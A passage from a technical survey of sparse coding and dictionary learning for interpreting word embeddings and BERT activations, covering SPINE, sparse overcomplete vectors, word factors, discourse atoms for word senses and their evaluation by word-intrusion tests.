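We can't tell from either result how close the learned atoms are to the true ones, because autoencoders with partly random weights performed nearly as well as fully trained ones in tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

On artificial data, a search with a good dictionary had its clearest advantage on new combinations of atoms. The language-model benchmarks don't test new combinations, because their training and test texts come from the same datasets. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that keeps chosen combinations of concepts out of the training text, and they leave building one to future work.

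## Sparse codes for word embeddings

### Why single coordinates mean little

Word embeddings work well in many language tasks, but people can seldom say what a single coordinate stands for. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi et al., 2017) examines the coordinates where the GloVe vector for "mathematics" has its largest values. The top words on one include "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational", and those on another include "robes", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses". The words are ranked by absolute value, so each list may mix words from opposite ends of a coordinate and look more random than the coordinate is. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Şenel, Utlu et al., 2017) uses more than 6,500 words in 110 categories and similarly finds that the vectors contain the categories, but that each category is spread unevenly over many coordinates.

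Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe learn a vector v for each word and a vector u for each context, and their training objective depends only on the inner products uᵀv. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that we can therefore multiply all the word vectors by any invertible matrix without affecting the fit, as long as we undo the change in the context vectors. The same is true of a dictionary and its codes when the codes don't have to be sparse.

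People usually compare words by cosine similarity, and a rotation leaves that unchanged too. Suppose "cat" and "dog" have these two-dimensional vectors:

| Change to the vectors | "cat" | "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.14, 0.99) | 0.60 |
| First coordinate doubled | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.83 |

All three versions fit the text equally well. The rotation splits "cat" equally between two coordinates but leaves its similarity to "dog" unchanged. In 300 dimensions, a rotation has 44,850 free parameters, so training is unlikely to produce readable axes by chance. We can remove this freedom by fixing as many context vectors as there are dimensions, as *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) does for one version of word2vec. This makes coordinates comparable between runs but not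 readable, because the fixed vectors are chosen arbitrarily.

A sparse code avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the rotation. If we rotate every embedding and every atom by the same matrix Q, the error ‖Qx − QDα‖ equals ‖x − Dα‖, so the best codes stay the same. This holds as long as the atoms can have negative entries.

### Picking the odd word out

To find out whether people can make sense of a dimension, researchers borrowed the word-intrusion test, which Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) designed for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves*. Topic models describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The test takes the five most probable words of a topic, adds a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and shuffles the six. A person then picks the word that doesn't belong.

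Most people pick "apple" as the intruder among "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow". If the five topic words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six. People can also agree on the wrong word. For a topic containing "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven of eight people picked "taxis", although it was one of the model's words for the topic.

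Chang and colleagues found that topic models with better predictions on unseen documents often had less coherent topics, so measuring fit to the data cannot replace asking people whether the topics are coherent.

The usual word intrusion test for embeddings asks a person to find the intruder among five words, four of which have the largest values on a dimension. Random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. The intruder ranks in the bottom half of words on that dimension but in the top tenth on some other dimension. In one set, "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity", the intruder was "identity".

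### Starting from co-occurrence statistics

Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embeddings in 2012. Their method is close to Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding, but its data points represent words instead of images. Each data point describes a word by the contexts in which it occurs in a large body of text. The word's code serves as its embedding, with one dimension for each atom.

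Subramanian and colleagues give a psychological reason for these constraints. When people describe a thing, they name a few properties it has and don't list the ones it lacks. Someone describing Pittsburgh may mention its bridges and weather, but not the absence of the Statue of Liberty.

Murphy and colleagues used the intrusion test and found that sparsity made the dimensions easier to interpret. But their method needs the co-occurrence statistics of a large corpus, and most people who use embeddings download pretrained ones.

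### Sparse overcomplete word vectors

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, therefore started from ready-made embeddings. For each word vector x they minimised

‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ + τ‖D‖²,

where the last term keeps the atoms from growing. The basic version allows negative coefficients. A second version requires non-negative ones and then replaces every nonzero coefficient with 1, so that a word's code is just a list of the atoms it uses. Finding the best binary code directly would be NP-hard.

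They applied the method to four sets of embeddings and tested the results on seven tasks. One task compares the similarity of word vectors with human ratings, and the other six train a classifier on the vectors, for example to detect whether a film review is positive. The table gives the average score over the seven tasks. The number of nonzero coefficients is calculated from the reported share of zeros.

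| Embedding | Dimensions | Atoms | Nonzero per word | Original score | Sparse | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 270 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| word2vec | 300 | 3,000 | 240 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Global Context | 50 | 500 | 10 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 67 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

The codes are more than 90 percent zeros, but a GloVe word still has about 270 nonzero entries, compared with 300 numbers in its original vector. A word in the multilingual set has more nonzero entries than its original vector had numbers. The binary codes did slightly better on average than the others, so for these tasks, which atoms a word used mattered more than the size of their coefficients.

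The higher scores are weaker evidence for sparse coding than they look, because the transformation gives a classifier ten or twenty times as many features. For GloVe, the average score rose steadily with the number of atoms up to 3,000. On word similarity, where no classifier can exploit the extra features, the sparse vectors scored higher than the originals for GloVe and Global Context but lower for the other two.

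For the intrusion test, Faruqui and colleagues took the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each of the four embeddings, before and after the transformation. Three people answered the resulting questions, with an average accuracy of 57 percent for the dense vectors and 71 percent for the sparse ones. The test covered only high-variance dimensions, so the others may not be as easy to read.

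### SPINE

Subramanian and colleagues replaced the search for each code with an autoencoder, which they describe as a variant of the k-sparse autoencoder, though it doesn't keep the k largest units. It has 1,000 hidden units whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, and it learns to reconstruct 300-dimensional embeddings after noise has corrupted them. They trained it on 15,000 common words. The loss is the average over all words of

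‖x − x̂‖² + Σⱼ αⱼ(1 − αⱼ),

plus Σⱼ max(0, ρ̂ⱼ − 0.15)², where x̂ is the reconstruction and ρ̂ⱼ is the average output of unit j.

The term with ρ̂ⱼ sets a target rate like the one in Ng's notes, but penalises only units that are too active. The term αⱼ(1 − αⱼ) penalises units that meet the target by being weakly active on every word. A unit that always outputs 0.15 gets a penalty of 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13 per word, while a unit that is fully on for 15 percent of the words and off for the rest gets none. Adding this term made the codes 22 percent sparser for GloVe and 67 percent sparser for word2vec, with similar reconstruction error.

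Their intrusion test used 300 dimensions from each set of vectors, chosen at random if the set had more than 300, and took the majority answer of three online workers. They also ran the method of Faruqui and colleagues with 1,000 atoms.

| Starting embedding | Original | Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

The original vectors did barely better than guessing. All three workers chose the same word in 22 percent of the GloVe questions, compared with 4 percent expected from random guessing, so people were still responding to some pattern in the words. In at least 53 percent of the questions, two or more workers agreed on a wrong word.

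These accuracies are much lower than the 57 percent for dense vectors and 71 percent for sparse vectors that Faruqui and colleagues measured. The two experiments used different embeddings, judges and scoring, but the choice of dimensions probably matters most, because a random dimension is likely to be less distinctive than one with high variance.

The comparison also favoured SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues had found that 1,000 units worked best for their own method, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had used 3,000 atoms for these embeddings. Subramanian and colleagues also tuned SPINE on an automatic measure of how well a dimension's top words belong together, which is close to what the intrusion test measures, while Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their method on word similarity. These differences probably don't explain the entire gap of 33 to 40 points, but the gap overstates the autoencoder's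 advantage.

Results on other tasks were mixed. Starting from GloVe, SPINE beat the original vectors on six of seven tasks. Starting from word2vec, it beat them on only three and lost to the method of Faruqui and colleagues on five. With 2,000 or more units, the dimensions became easier to interpret, but performance on the tasks fell sharply. In the extreme case that Subramanian and colleagues describe, every word has its own unit, so every dimension is perfectly clear but the code no longer shows that any two words are related.

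Readable dimensions don't require a sparse code. In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) only rotated the dense vectors, which preserves all the similarities between words. They report that the rotated vectors did better than both the original vectors and sparse overcomplete vectors, on interpretability and on other tasks. But like ICA, a rotation can't give more axes than the embedding has dimensions.

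### Word factors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, used sparse coding to examine existing embeddings instead of replacing them. They learned 1,000 atoms, which they call word factors, from 300-dimensional embeddings, with non-negative coefficients and an L1 penalty of λ = 0.5. They used FISTA to find the codes and sampled words in proportion to their frequency in the text. Training took two to three hours on one graphics card.

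To name a factor, they multiplied its coefficient for each word by the word's frequency, then read the top words that together made up 20 percent of the total, usually about a hundred words. One list contained "hospital", "physician", "nurse" and "clinic", so they named the factor "medical". Other factors were grammatical, such as one for superlatives ("strongest", "funniest", "largest").

Factors can separate meanings that an embedding mixes. The main factors in the vector for "apple" were "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism". The vector for "king" contained a "bedding" factor when GloVe had been trained on text from the web, where mentions of king-size beds are common, but not when it had been trained on Wikipedia. In Wikipedia, "king" appeared more than 30 times as often with the top words of the "royal" factor as with those of the "bedding" factor, which supports this explanation.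 When Zhang and colleagues added four times the "female" factor to the vector for "king", the nearest word to the result was "queen". Adding the "vehicle" factor to "hospital" gave "ambulance". They chose these examples themselves, so we don't know how often such additions fail.

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader check with 14 standard sets of analogy questions, such as "Athens is to Greece as Beijing is to what?" People had written each set around a relationship they considered important, such as gender, nationality or verb tense. The researchers found a few factors that captured each set's relationship, even though the algorithm had never seen the questions.

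The usual way to answer "bad is to worse as cheap is to what?" is to compute "worse" − "bad" + "cheap" from the word vectors and take the nearest word, which gives "cheapest" instead of "cheaper". Zhang and colleagues grouped factors that tend to be active on the same words, and accepted an answer only if the relevant group was more active on it than on the words of the opposite category. For example, they accepted "queen" only if the "female" group was more active on it than on any male word in the set.

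They also used factors to write three new sets of questions:

- **Ideology:** "collectivist" is to "collectivism" as "liberal" is to "liberalism".
- **Profession:** "entertain" is to "entertainer" as "poem" is to "poet".
- **Adjective to verb:** "sensational" is to "sensationalize" as "marginal" is to "marginalize".

The table gives the accuracy with GloVe vectors.

| Questions | Vector arithmetic alone | With factor groups |
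|---|---|---|
| 14 standard sets together | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| Ideology | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| Profession | 36.3% | 53.8% |
| Adjective to verb | 24.4% | 26.3% |

Overall accuracy also rose for the three other embeddings that Zhang and colleagues tested. But the method uses information that vector arithmetic doesn't have: which factor group fits the set and which words belong to the opposite category. The new sets are also a circular test, because the questions came from the same factors that help answer them. The match with the 14 standard sets is better evidence, since people wrote those sets without knowing the factors. It would be stronger if someone else had judged the match.

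Zhang and colleagues report that they couldn't identify just under 10 percent of the factors. Some were weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary. Others seemed to group rare words or common words together regardless of meaning, which they suspect is a side effect of drawing common words more often during training. They think some of the unclear factors may turn out to have a meaning after more study. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model that predicts protein structure, where almost none of the most frequently active dictionary atoms were clearly interpretable.

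### What the top words leave out

An atom whose top words look coherent can still be active on many unrelated words. An atom would easily pass the intrusion test if its four largest coefficients were for animal words, even if it also had small coefficients for two thousand words with nothing in common.

The experiments on word embeddings leave open whether an atom's weak coefficients match its apparent meaning. A SPINE unit at its target rate could be fully on for 2,250 of the 15,000 training words, but the word intrusion test shows only four of them. The intruder comes from the bottom half of the ranking, where nearly all the coefficients in a sparse code are zero, so people never see a word on which the atom is weakly active. The binary codes of Faruqui and colleagues count weak coefficients as much as strong ones and still worked well in classification. This is some indirect evidence that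 the weak coefficients did little harm there, but they may not have matched the atom's apparent meaning.

Zhang and colleagues read much further down the list, but those words still account for only a fifth of a factor's weighted activity. Some of their longer lists are less coherent than the first dozen words alone. The list for mobile technology begins with "ipad", "iphone" and "ios", but it also includes "ipcc" and "aria".

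In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) later tested weak activations directly, using sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model. They divided each atom's activations into ten equal groups by strength. Each question showed four short passages from the same group and an intruder on which the atom was inactive, so guessing would again succeed 20 percent of the time. They answered the questions themselves for 56 atoms, with 65 percent accuracy overall and 78 percent for the strongest activations. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance.

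They also tested whether passages that activate an atom weakly resemble those that activate it strongly. All five passages in this test activated the atom, but the intruder came from a different strength group. When the intruder came from the weakest group and the other four from the strongest, a language model found it 51 percent of the time. If the weak and strong passages had looked alike, the model should have done no better than guessing, which would be right 20 percent of the time. A name based on an atom's strongest examples may therefore fit its weakest ones poorly.

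## Word senses as a sum of atoms

Zhang and colleagues found that the vector for "apple" combined factors for technology and fruit. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had already argued that ambiguous words in general have vectors of this kind. They claim that the vector for a word with several senses is approximately a weighted sum of one vector per sense. For "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening, this gives

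v(tie) ≈ β₁ v(tie₁) + β₂ v(tie₂) + β₃ v(tie₃).

The sense vectors are hypothetical. They are the vectors an embedding algorithm would have learned if each sense had its own spelling.

Many researchers at the time thought that a word's senses could not be recovered from a single vector, and some gave each sense its own vector. If a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, as the paper claims, sparse coding can recover the senses from ordinary embeddings. The final version of the paper, published in 2018, supports this claim with two theorems.

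### A drifting topic that emits words

The theorems rest on a model of text from an earlier paper by the same five people, *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015). A discourse vector c represents what the text is about at a given point. It drifts slowly, so neighbouring words come from similar topics. At each step the model emits a word w with probability

P(w | c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c,

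where Z_c makes the probabilities add up to one. A word whose vector has an inner product of 5 with c is about 7 times as likely as a word with 3, and about 150 times as likely as a word with 0. When Arora and colleagues fitted the model to Wikipedia, each discourse vector put most of its probability on roughly 100 words.

The theorems use a simplified version of the drift, in which each window of n words has a single discourse vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ.

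### The two theorems

Let u_w be the average of the word vectors in all the windows that contain w. The first theorem states that

v_w ≈ A u_w,

with the same matrix A for every word. The proof compares two ways of estimating the discourse vector:

1. Assume that the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, like a Gaussian with variance s² along each axis. Then Z_c is close to a constant times exp(s²‖c‖²/2).
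2. If we know only that a window contains w, Bayes's rule gives a Gaussian distribution for c with mean (Σ⁻¹ + s²I)⁻¹ v_w.
3. If we know all n words in the window, the mean is (Σ⁻¹ + ns²I)⁻¹ times the sum of their vectors.
4. Averaging the estimate from step 3 over all windows that contain w must give the estimate from step 2. Solving for v_w gives A = n(Σ⁻¹ + s²I)(Σ⁻¹ + ns²I)⁻¹.

The second theorem follows from how averages combine. Suppose "tie" appears in 300 windows about clothing and 100 about matches. The average over all 400 windows is 0.75 times the clothing average plus 0.25 times the match average. Multiplying by A turns each average into the vector for that sense, so

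v(tie) ≈ 0.75 v(tie₁) + 0.25 v(tie₂).

In general, the weight of each sense is its share of the word's uses.

Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018) applied the first theorem in *A La Carte Embedding*. They estimated A by linear regression on existing word vectors, and it recovered those vectors from the words' contexts with an average cosine of 0.9 or more. They then left 300 words out of the regression and used A to compute a vector for each from a definition alone. The word's original vector had a median rank of 165.5 among the computed vector's nearest neighbours, in a vocabulary of about 259,000 words. Averaging without A gave a median rank of 3,381. This is good evidence that a single linear map works for most words, although the regression would find the best map whether or not it had the form in step 4.

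### Do real vectors add up this way?

To test the second theorem, Arora and colleagues merged pairs of unrelated words, replacing every occurrence of either word with a new pseudoword. They then trained embeddings on the altered text and compared each pseudoword's vector with the predicted sum. For GloVe, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with either 10 or 1,000 pairs, and 0.77 with 30,000. The drop is unsurprising because 30,000 pairs cover roughly the whole vocabulary, so nearly every context word had become ambiguous too.

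A high cosine doesn't confirm the weights, however. In the 2016 version of the paper, a similar experiment kept all the other word vectors fixed. The merged vector lay very close to the plane of the two original vectors, with an average cosine of 0.97. But the more frequent word had a weight of about 1, and the rarer one had a weight of about

1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r,

where r is the ratio of their frequencies. For a ratio of 3 to 1, the rarer word's weight is 0.76, far more than the theorem's weights would give it. Arora and colleagues attributed this to the logarithm in many embedding methods, which fit the logarithms of co-occurrence frequencies and so shrink the difference between common and rare uses.

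The table shows what the weights imply for a word with a 3-to-1 ratio, if the two sense vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

| Weights | Cosine with common sense | Cosine with rare sense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 (theorem) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 0.76 (2016 experiment) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Equal | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The cosine between the vectors in the first two rows is 0.95, so we can't determine which weights are right from a cosine of 0.91 between a pseudoword and its predicted vector.

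Real senses are harder to test than pseudowords made by merging words, because we rarely know which sense each occurrence has. Arora and colleagues built vectors for the senses listed in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and measured how close each word's vector was to the nearest weighted sum of its sense vectors. The fit was looser than for small numbers of pseudowords, even though this test allows any weights.

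Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, used Wikipedia's links as sense labels. For example, a link from "apple" may lead to a page about a food or an organisation. They trained a vector for each word and for each of its 34 possible classes, then tested how well a small neural network could identify all of a word's classes from its ordinary vector or from a sum of its class vectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ordinary word vectors scored 0.790, sums with equal weights scored 0.844, and sums weighted by frequency scored 0.763.

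Ordinary vectors therefore seem to give rare senses more weight than the theorem predicts but less than an equal share, which fits the 2016 experiment. The extra weight is often too small to make a rare sense recognizable. Recognition fell sharply for classes that made up less than about 30 percent of a word's uses, so the rare sense in the 3-to-1 example, at 25 percent, would already be hard to find.

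The assumption in step 1 is also inaccurate. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the vectors in every embedding they tested share a large common component, between a sixth and a half as long as the average vector. After they removed it, much of the remaining variation lay in about 10 of the 300 dimensions. They measured evenness by dividing the smallest value of Z_c by the largest, over a set of directions for c. This ratio would be 1 for perfectly even vectors, but it was 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe. Removing the common component and the two or three strongest directions raised these figures to 0.95 and 0.6. They also showed that a version of the 2015 model still works if the vectors are evenly spread only around a shifted centre, within a smaller space. The theorems plausibly explain why senses add up, but they don't prove it for real embeddings.

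### One dictionary for all words

Even if the sum is exact, we can't recover the senses of "tie" from its vector alone. Whatever vector we choose for the first sense, we can find a second that gives the same sum. If v(tie) is (0.75, 0.25) and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the senses could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), but they could also be (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, −1.4).

Other words supply the missing information. The clothing sense of "tie" occurs in the same kind of text as "trousers" and "blouse", so one vector for clothing should help represent all three. Arora and colleagues therefore learned a single dictionary for the whole vocabulary and called its elements discourse atoms. Each atom is a direction in the embedding space, so we can interpret it as a topic in the model and describe it by its nearest words.

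The word vectors had 300 dimensions, covered about 60,000 words, and were trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. K-SVD learned about 2,000 atoms and represented each word with at most five of them. Each atom is therefore used for up to 150 words on average, which makes it difficult for an atom to fit the peculiarities of a single word. Nearly all the coefficients were positive, although the algorithm does not require this.

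The table lists the atoms for two words.

| Word | Words nearest to the atom | Apparent topic |
|---|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse, waistcoat | Clothing |
| | season, teams, winning | Sports leagues |
| | scoreline, goalless, equaliser | Football scores |
| | wires, cables, wiring | Electrical wiring |
| | operatic, soprano, mezzo | Opera |
| spring | beginning, until, months | Dates |
| | dampers, brakes, suspension | Vehicle parts |
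| | flower, flowers, flowering | Plants |
| | creek, brook, river | Streams |
| | humid, winters, summers | Climate |

Several atoms clearly correspond to senses, such as the metal spring in a car's suspension and the spring that feeds a stream. But "tie" also has an atom for opera, which is not one of its senses, and an atom for wiring, which matches one only loosely at best. Arora and colleagues note that the last atom or two are often mistakes.

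They also ran sparse coding on the atoms themselves. This produced 200 broader "meta-atoms", and each original atom used at most two of them. The atom for biochemistry, for example, was approximately a sum of the meta-atoms for biology and chemistry.

### Sorting passages by sense

In word sense induction, a program groups passages containing an ambiguous word by meaning, without being given a list of senses. *Topology of Word Embeddings* (2020) describes the standard test from the SemEval 2010 competition, which has 8,915 passages for 50 nouns and 50 verbs.

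The two scores used to measure the result favour different behaviour. The F-score measures how closely the pairs of passages that share a group match the pairs that share a sense. It can be high even for a program that puts all of a word's passages in one group. If 80 percent of the passages have one sense and 20 percent another, this program gets an F-score of 81 percent. The V-measure gives it zero, but tends to favour programs that make many small groups.

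Arora and colleagues compared their method with several that learn separate sense vectors. With two groups per word, it had the highest F-score, slightly ahead of a method from Jiaqi Mu and colleagues. With five groups, Mu's method had the higher V-measure. Atoms are therefore competitive on this task but not clearly better. The comparison also omitted the system from *Sense Embedding Learning for Word Sense Induction* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2016), which had outperformed every original entrant in the competition.

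The final version of the paper also includes a test of word similarity in context. Results on similarity tests call for caution, because Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall showed in *Coming to Your Senses* that separating words by their true senses can lower scores on ordinary word similarity tests.

### The police lineup

Arora and colleagues designed their own test, which people can also take. They chose 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total. For each sense, college students picked eight related words from WordNet and online dictionaries. For the tool sense of "axe", they picked "handle", "harvest", "cutting", "split", "tool", "wood", "battle" and "chop". The program is given an ambiguous word and must pick out its true senses from a lineup of 20. The lineup contains all the true senses, and the rest are random senses of other words.

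The program collects the atoms of the target word and its inflected forms, such as "ties" and "tied". For each atom, it scores each sense by how similar the sense's eight words are to the atom and the target word, compared with their similarity to the average atom and the average word. It keeps the two highest-scoring senses for each atom and returns the top few of these.

When the program returned four senses, 65 percent of its choices were correct (precision), and it found 75 percent of the true senses (recall). A word has 3.5 true senses on average, so the program found about 2.6 of them. Random choices would be correct 18 percent of the time. The program did about as well as graduate students who were non-native speakers with 7 to 10 years of experience with English, but worse than native speakers.

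In the 2016 version, which reported slightly lower scores overall, Arora and colleagues repeated the test with other embeddings. GloVe lost less than one percentage point in both precision and recall. Word2vec lost 2.3 points in precision and 4.9 in recall, while the non-negative sparse embeddings of Murphy and colleagues lost 23 points in each. The result therefore doesn't depend on using embeddings from Arora and colleagues' own model.

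Three older programs that find senses by clustering a graph of related words did little better than chance. One of their clusters for "abstract" was "dog, dogs, breed". These programs were built to sort web search results, where such a cluster would do no harm because a search for "abstract" wouldn't return pages about dogs.

The lineup is easier than listing a word's senses from scratch. The wrong answers come from random words, so they usually concern a different topic, and the program rarely has to distinguish closely related meanings. The scoring also uses the similarity between the sense and the word's own vector, so the results may not be due to the atoms alone.

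### Atoms and dictionary senses

An atom represents a topic, and topics don't match dictionary senses one to one. An atom can be coarser than a sense, because about 2,000 atoms have to cover the senses of 60,000 words. Two senses that occur in similar text are likely to share an atom. Arora and colleagues give the example of painting a wall and painting a mural. People disagree about whether these are different senses, but a method based on neighbouring words can separate them only if the neighbouring words differ.

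A single sense can also span several atoms. "Tie" has one atom for sports leagues and another for football scores, and "spring" has three for the season, which cover dates, flowers and climate.

A related problem is that every word gets the same number of atoms. Five per word gave the best results, and Arora and colleagues report that varying the number with a word's frequency was no better. But five is more than a word with one sense needs and too few for a word with ten. Mahabal, Roth and Mittal (2018), in *Robust Handling of Polysemy via Sparse Representations*, criticise any method that fixes the number of senses before the word is used in a task. For example, "whale" appears in text about mammals and in text about sea creatures without having two meanings. Their system keeps a long, sparse list of each word's contexts and selects the relevant ones when it compares words.

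As a partial remedy, Arora and colleagues propose having a person look through the 20 atoms closest to a word and pick out the real senses. This usually finds the senses that the first five atoms miss. The atoms can also reveal senses that a dictionary lacks. The program's first choice of sentence to illustrate "ring" used the mathematical sense, which WordNet didn't include.

About 100 of the 2,000 atoms, or 5 percent, had no apparent meaning. Some were active on very many words, and others had no words close to them. Arora and colleagues removed these atoms before the tests. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues were unable to identify almost 10 percent of their factors.

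They settled on 2,000 atoms by running K-SVD from several random starts. A large fraction of the atoms in one dictionary had a close match in another, and merging two dictionaries and removing duplicates left about as many atoms as one dictionary had. This suggests that the atoms don't just depend on one random start. But the two theorems are about the sum, and don't show that K-SVD finds the true senses. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem doesn't apply either, because there are about 265 trillion ways to choose five atoms from 2,000, and 60,000 words are far too few to cover them.

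The model also greatly simplifies text. It ignores word order and grammar, and it assumes that each window has only one topic, so it can't account for a sentence that uses "tie" to mean both a garment and a football match. The method worked better for nouns than for other parts of speech, possibly because the topic of a passage reveals less about the sense of a verb or adjective.

*Topology of Word Embeddings* instead treats the space of words as a surface that is pinched together at ambiguous words, so that different meanings lead away from the same point. Its measure of this pinching correlates with the number of meanings a word has. This account doesn't necessarily conflict with the sum-of-atoms account, because it describes how a word's neighbours are arranged, while the sum of atoms describes how the word's vector breaks down into parts.

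### Later uses of discourse atoms

Some of the clearest later successes use atoms as topics instead of senses. In *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths*, Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues (2021) applied K-SVD to embeddings trained on reports of more than 300,000 violent deaths in the United States. They chose 225 atoms to balance three measures: how well the words in each topic belong together, how much the topics differ, and how much of the variation in the word vectors the atoms explain.

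To find the topics of a report, the researchers moved a ten-word window through it, estimated the discourse vector at each position, and assigned the nearest atom. They estimated the vector by averaging the window's word vectors, with less weight on common words, and then removing the component shared by all windows. The topics included physical aggression, preparation for death, and sedative and pain medications, and many had no equivalent in the database's existing categories.

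Because the atoms lie in the same space as the words, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues could measure how close each topic was to words about women or men. This closeness predicted fairly well which topics were more common in reports about female victims (rank correlation 0.69). The correlation shows that the atoms capture real patterns in the reports, but the researchers named the topics themselves and did not test whether the atoms separate word senses. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) uses the same technique to find topics in writing about artificial intelligence.

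Other work connects discourse atoms to sparse autoencoders. *xSense* (2018) trains a k-sparse autoencoder on word embeddings and equates the columns of its decoder with discourse atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives the training objective of a sparse autoencoder from a topic model. It treats each feature as a "topic atom" and the feature's activation as the weight of that topic in a document.

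Transformers compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, so the context can in principle select one sense, but the senses are not completely separated. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that 18 to 36 percent of the active sparse autoencoder features they examined on ambiguous words responded to both senses alike.

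## Dictionary learning on transformer activations

### A new vector for every occurrence

GloVe and word2vec give "apple" the same vector in a recipe and in a phone review, but a transformer computes a new vector for each occurrence at each layer. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied dictionary learning to BERT base, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors.

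Transformers provide plenty of training data for dictionary learning. Arora and colleagues had about 60,000 word vectors to learn from, and BERT produces that many across its layers from a text of only 5,000 words. Because each vector depends on the surrounding text, an atom can also represent something no single word expresses, such as a grammatical construction.

Most researchers at the time studied transformers with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A probe can only find structure that someone has thought of and labelled. Yun and colleagues wanted a method that could also find patterns nobody had looked for. The team included Olshausen, who had co-written the 1996 papers on natural images, and Yann LeCun, who had worked on fast encoders. They found each code by a full search with FISTA instead of using a fast encoder.

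### One dictionary for all layers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at layer 8 should still contain what the earlier layers added. Yun and colleagues therefore pooled the vectors from different layers and learned a single dictionary, whose atoms they call transformer factors. The vector is only approximately a sum in BERT, which rescales it after each addition. credwood, who adapted the code, writes in the newsletter *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that the program uses every other layer and splits the text into snippets by length instead of by sentence.

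Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 200 vectors.
2. Hold the dictionary fixed and use FISTA to find the code of each vector x, minimising ½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁ with no negative coefficients.
3. Hold the codes fixed and move the atoms one step to reduce the sum of ‖x − Dα‖²/f over the batch, where f is how often the token occurs in the text.
4. Keep the length of every atom at or below one.

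Dividing by f gives rare words more weight, so that every word has the same total influence. Without this correction, the dictionary would mostly fit common words. If "the" occurs 10,000 times as often as "waistcoat", 10,000 times as many of its vectors enter the batches. Zhang and colleagues had suspected this problem in their own word factors.

Yun and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 and settled on 0.27. FISTA usually converged within 300 steps, but they ran 1,000 to be safe. Training used 200,000 batches, or 40 million vectors, and took about two days on one graphics card.

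The paper doesn't state how many atoms the dictionary had. It says that there are "typically" more atoms than dimensions, which would make the dictionary overcomplete, but Templeton and colleagues later described the work as non-overcomplete. The highest-numbered published factor is 322, which is compatible with either description. If the dictionary had fewer than 768 atoms, the results could show that BERT's 768-dimensional vectors contain readable directions, but not that there are more such directions than dimensions.

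To see where in the network a factor emerges, Yun and colleagues averaged its 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer. Plotted across the layers, this importance score gave fairly smooth curves. Factors that peak early and then fade slowly mostly correspond to the meaning of a word. Those that build up gradually and peak after layer 6 mostly correspond to constructions or longer patterns. The same plot for single coordinates of BERT's vectors showed no clear pattern. The score reflects only a factor's largest coefficients, so a factor that is active on a thousand words can score as high as one that is active on a million.

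### The word "left"

The best-tested factor, number 30, responds to "left" as a verb. At layer 0, its strongest examples include "left his family", "left hand" and "left wing". The vector at that layer depends only on the token and its position, so it cannot distinguish these uses. At layer 2 most of the strongest examples are verbs, and by layer 4 all of them are.

To measure this, Yun and colleagues took every sentence containing "left" from the Brown corpus, where people have labeled each word's part of speech. They fitted a logistic regression using only the coefficient of factor 30 at layer 4, and compared it with two part-of-speech taggers.

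| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceptron tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT, fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Factor 30 at layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

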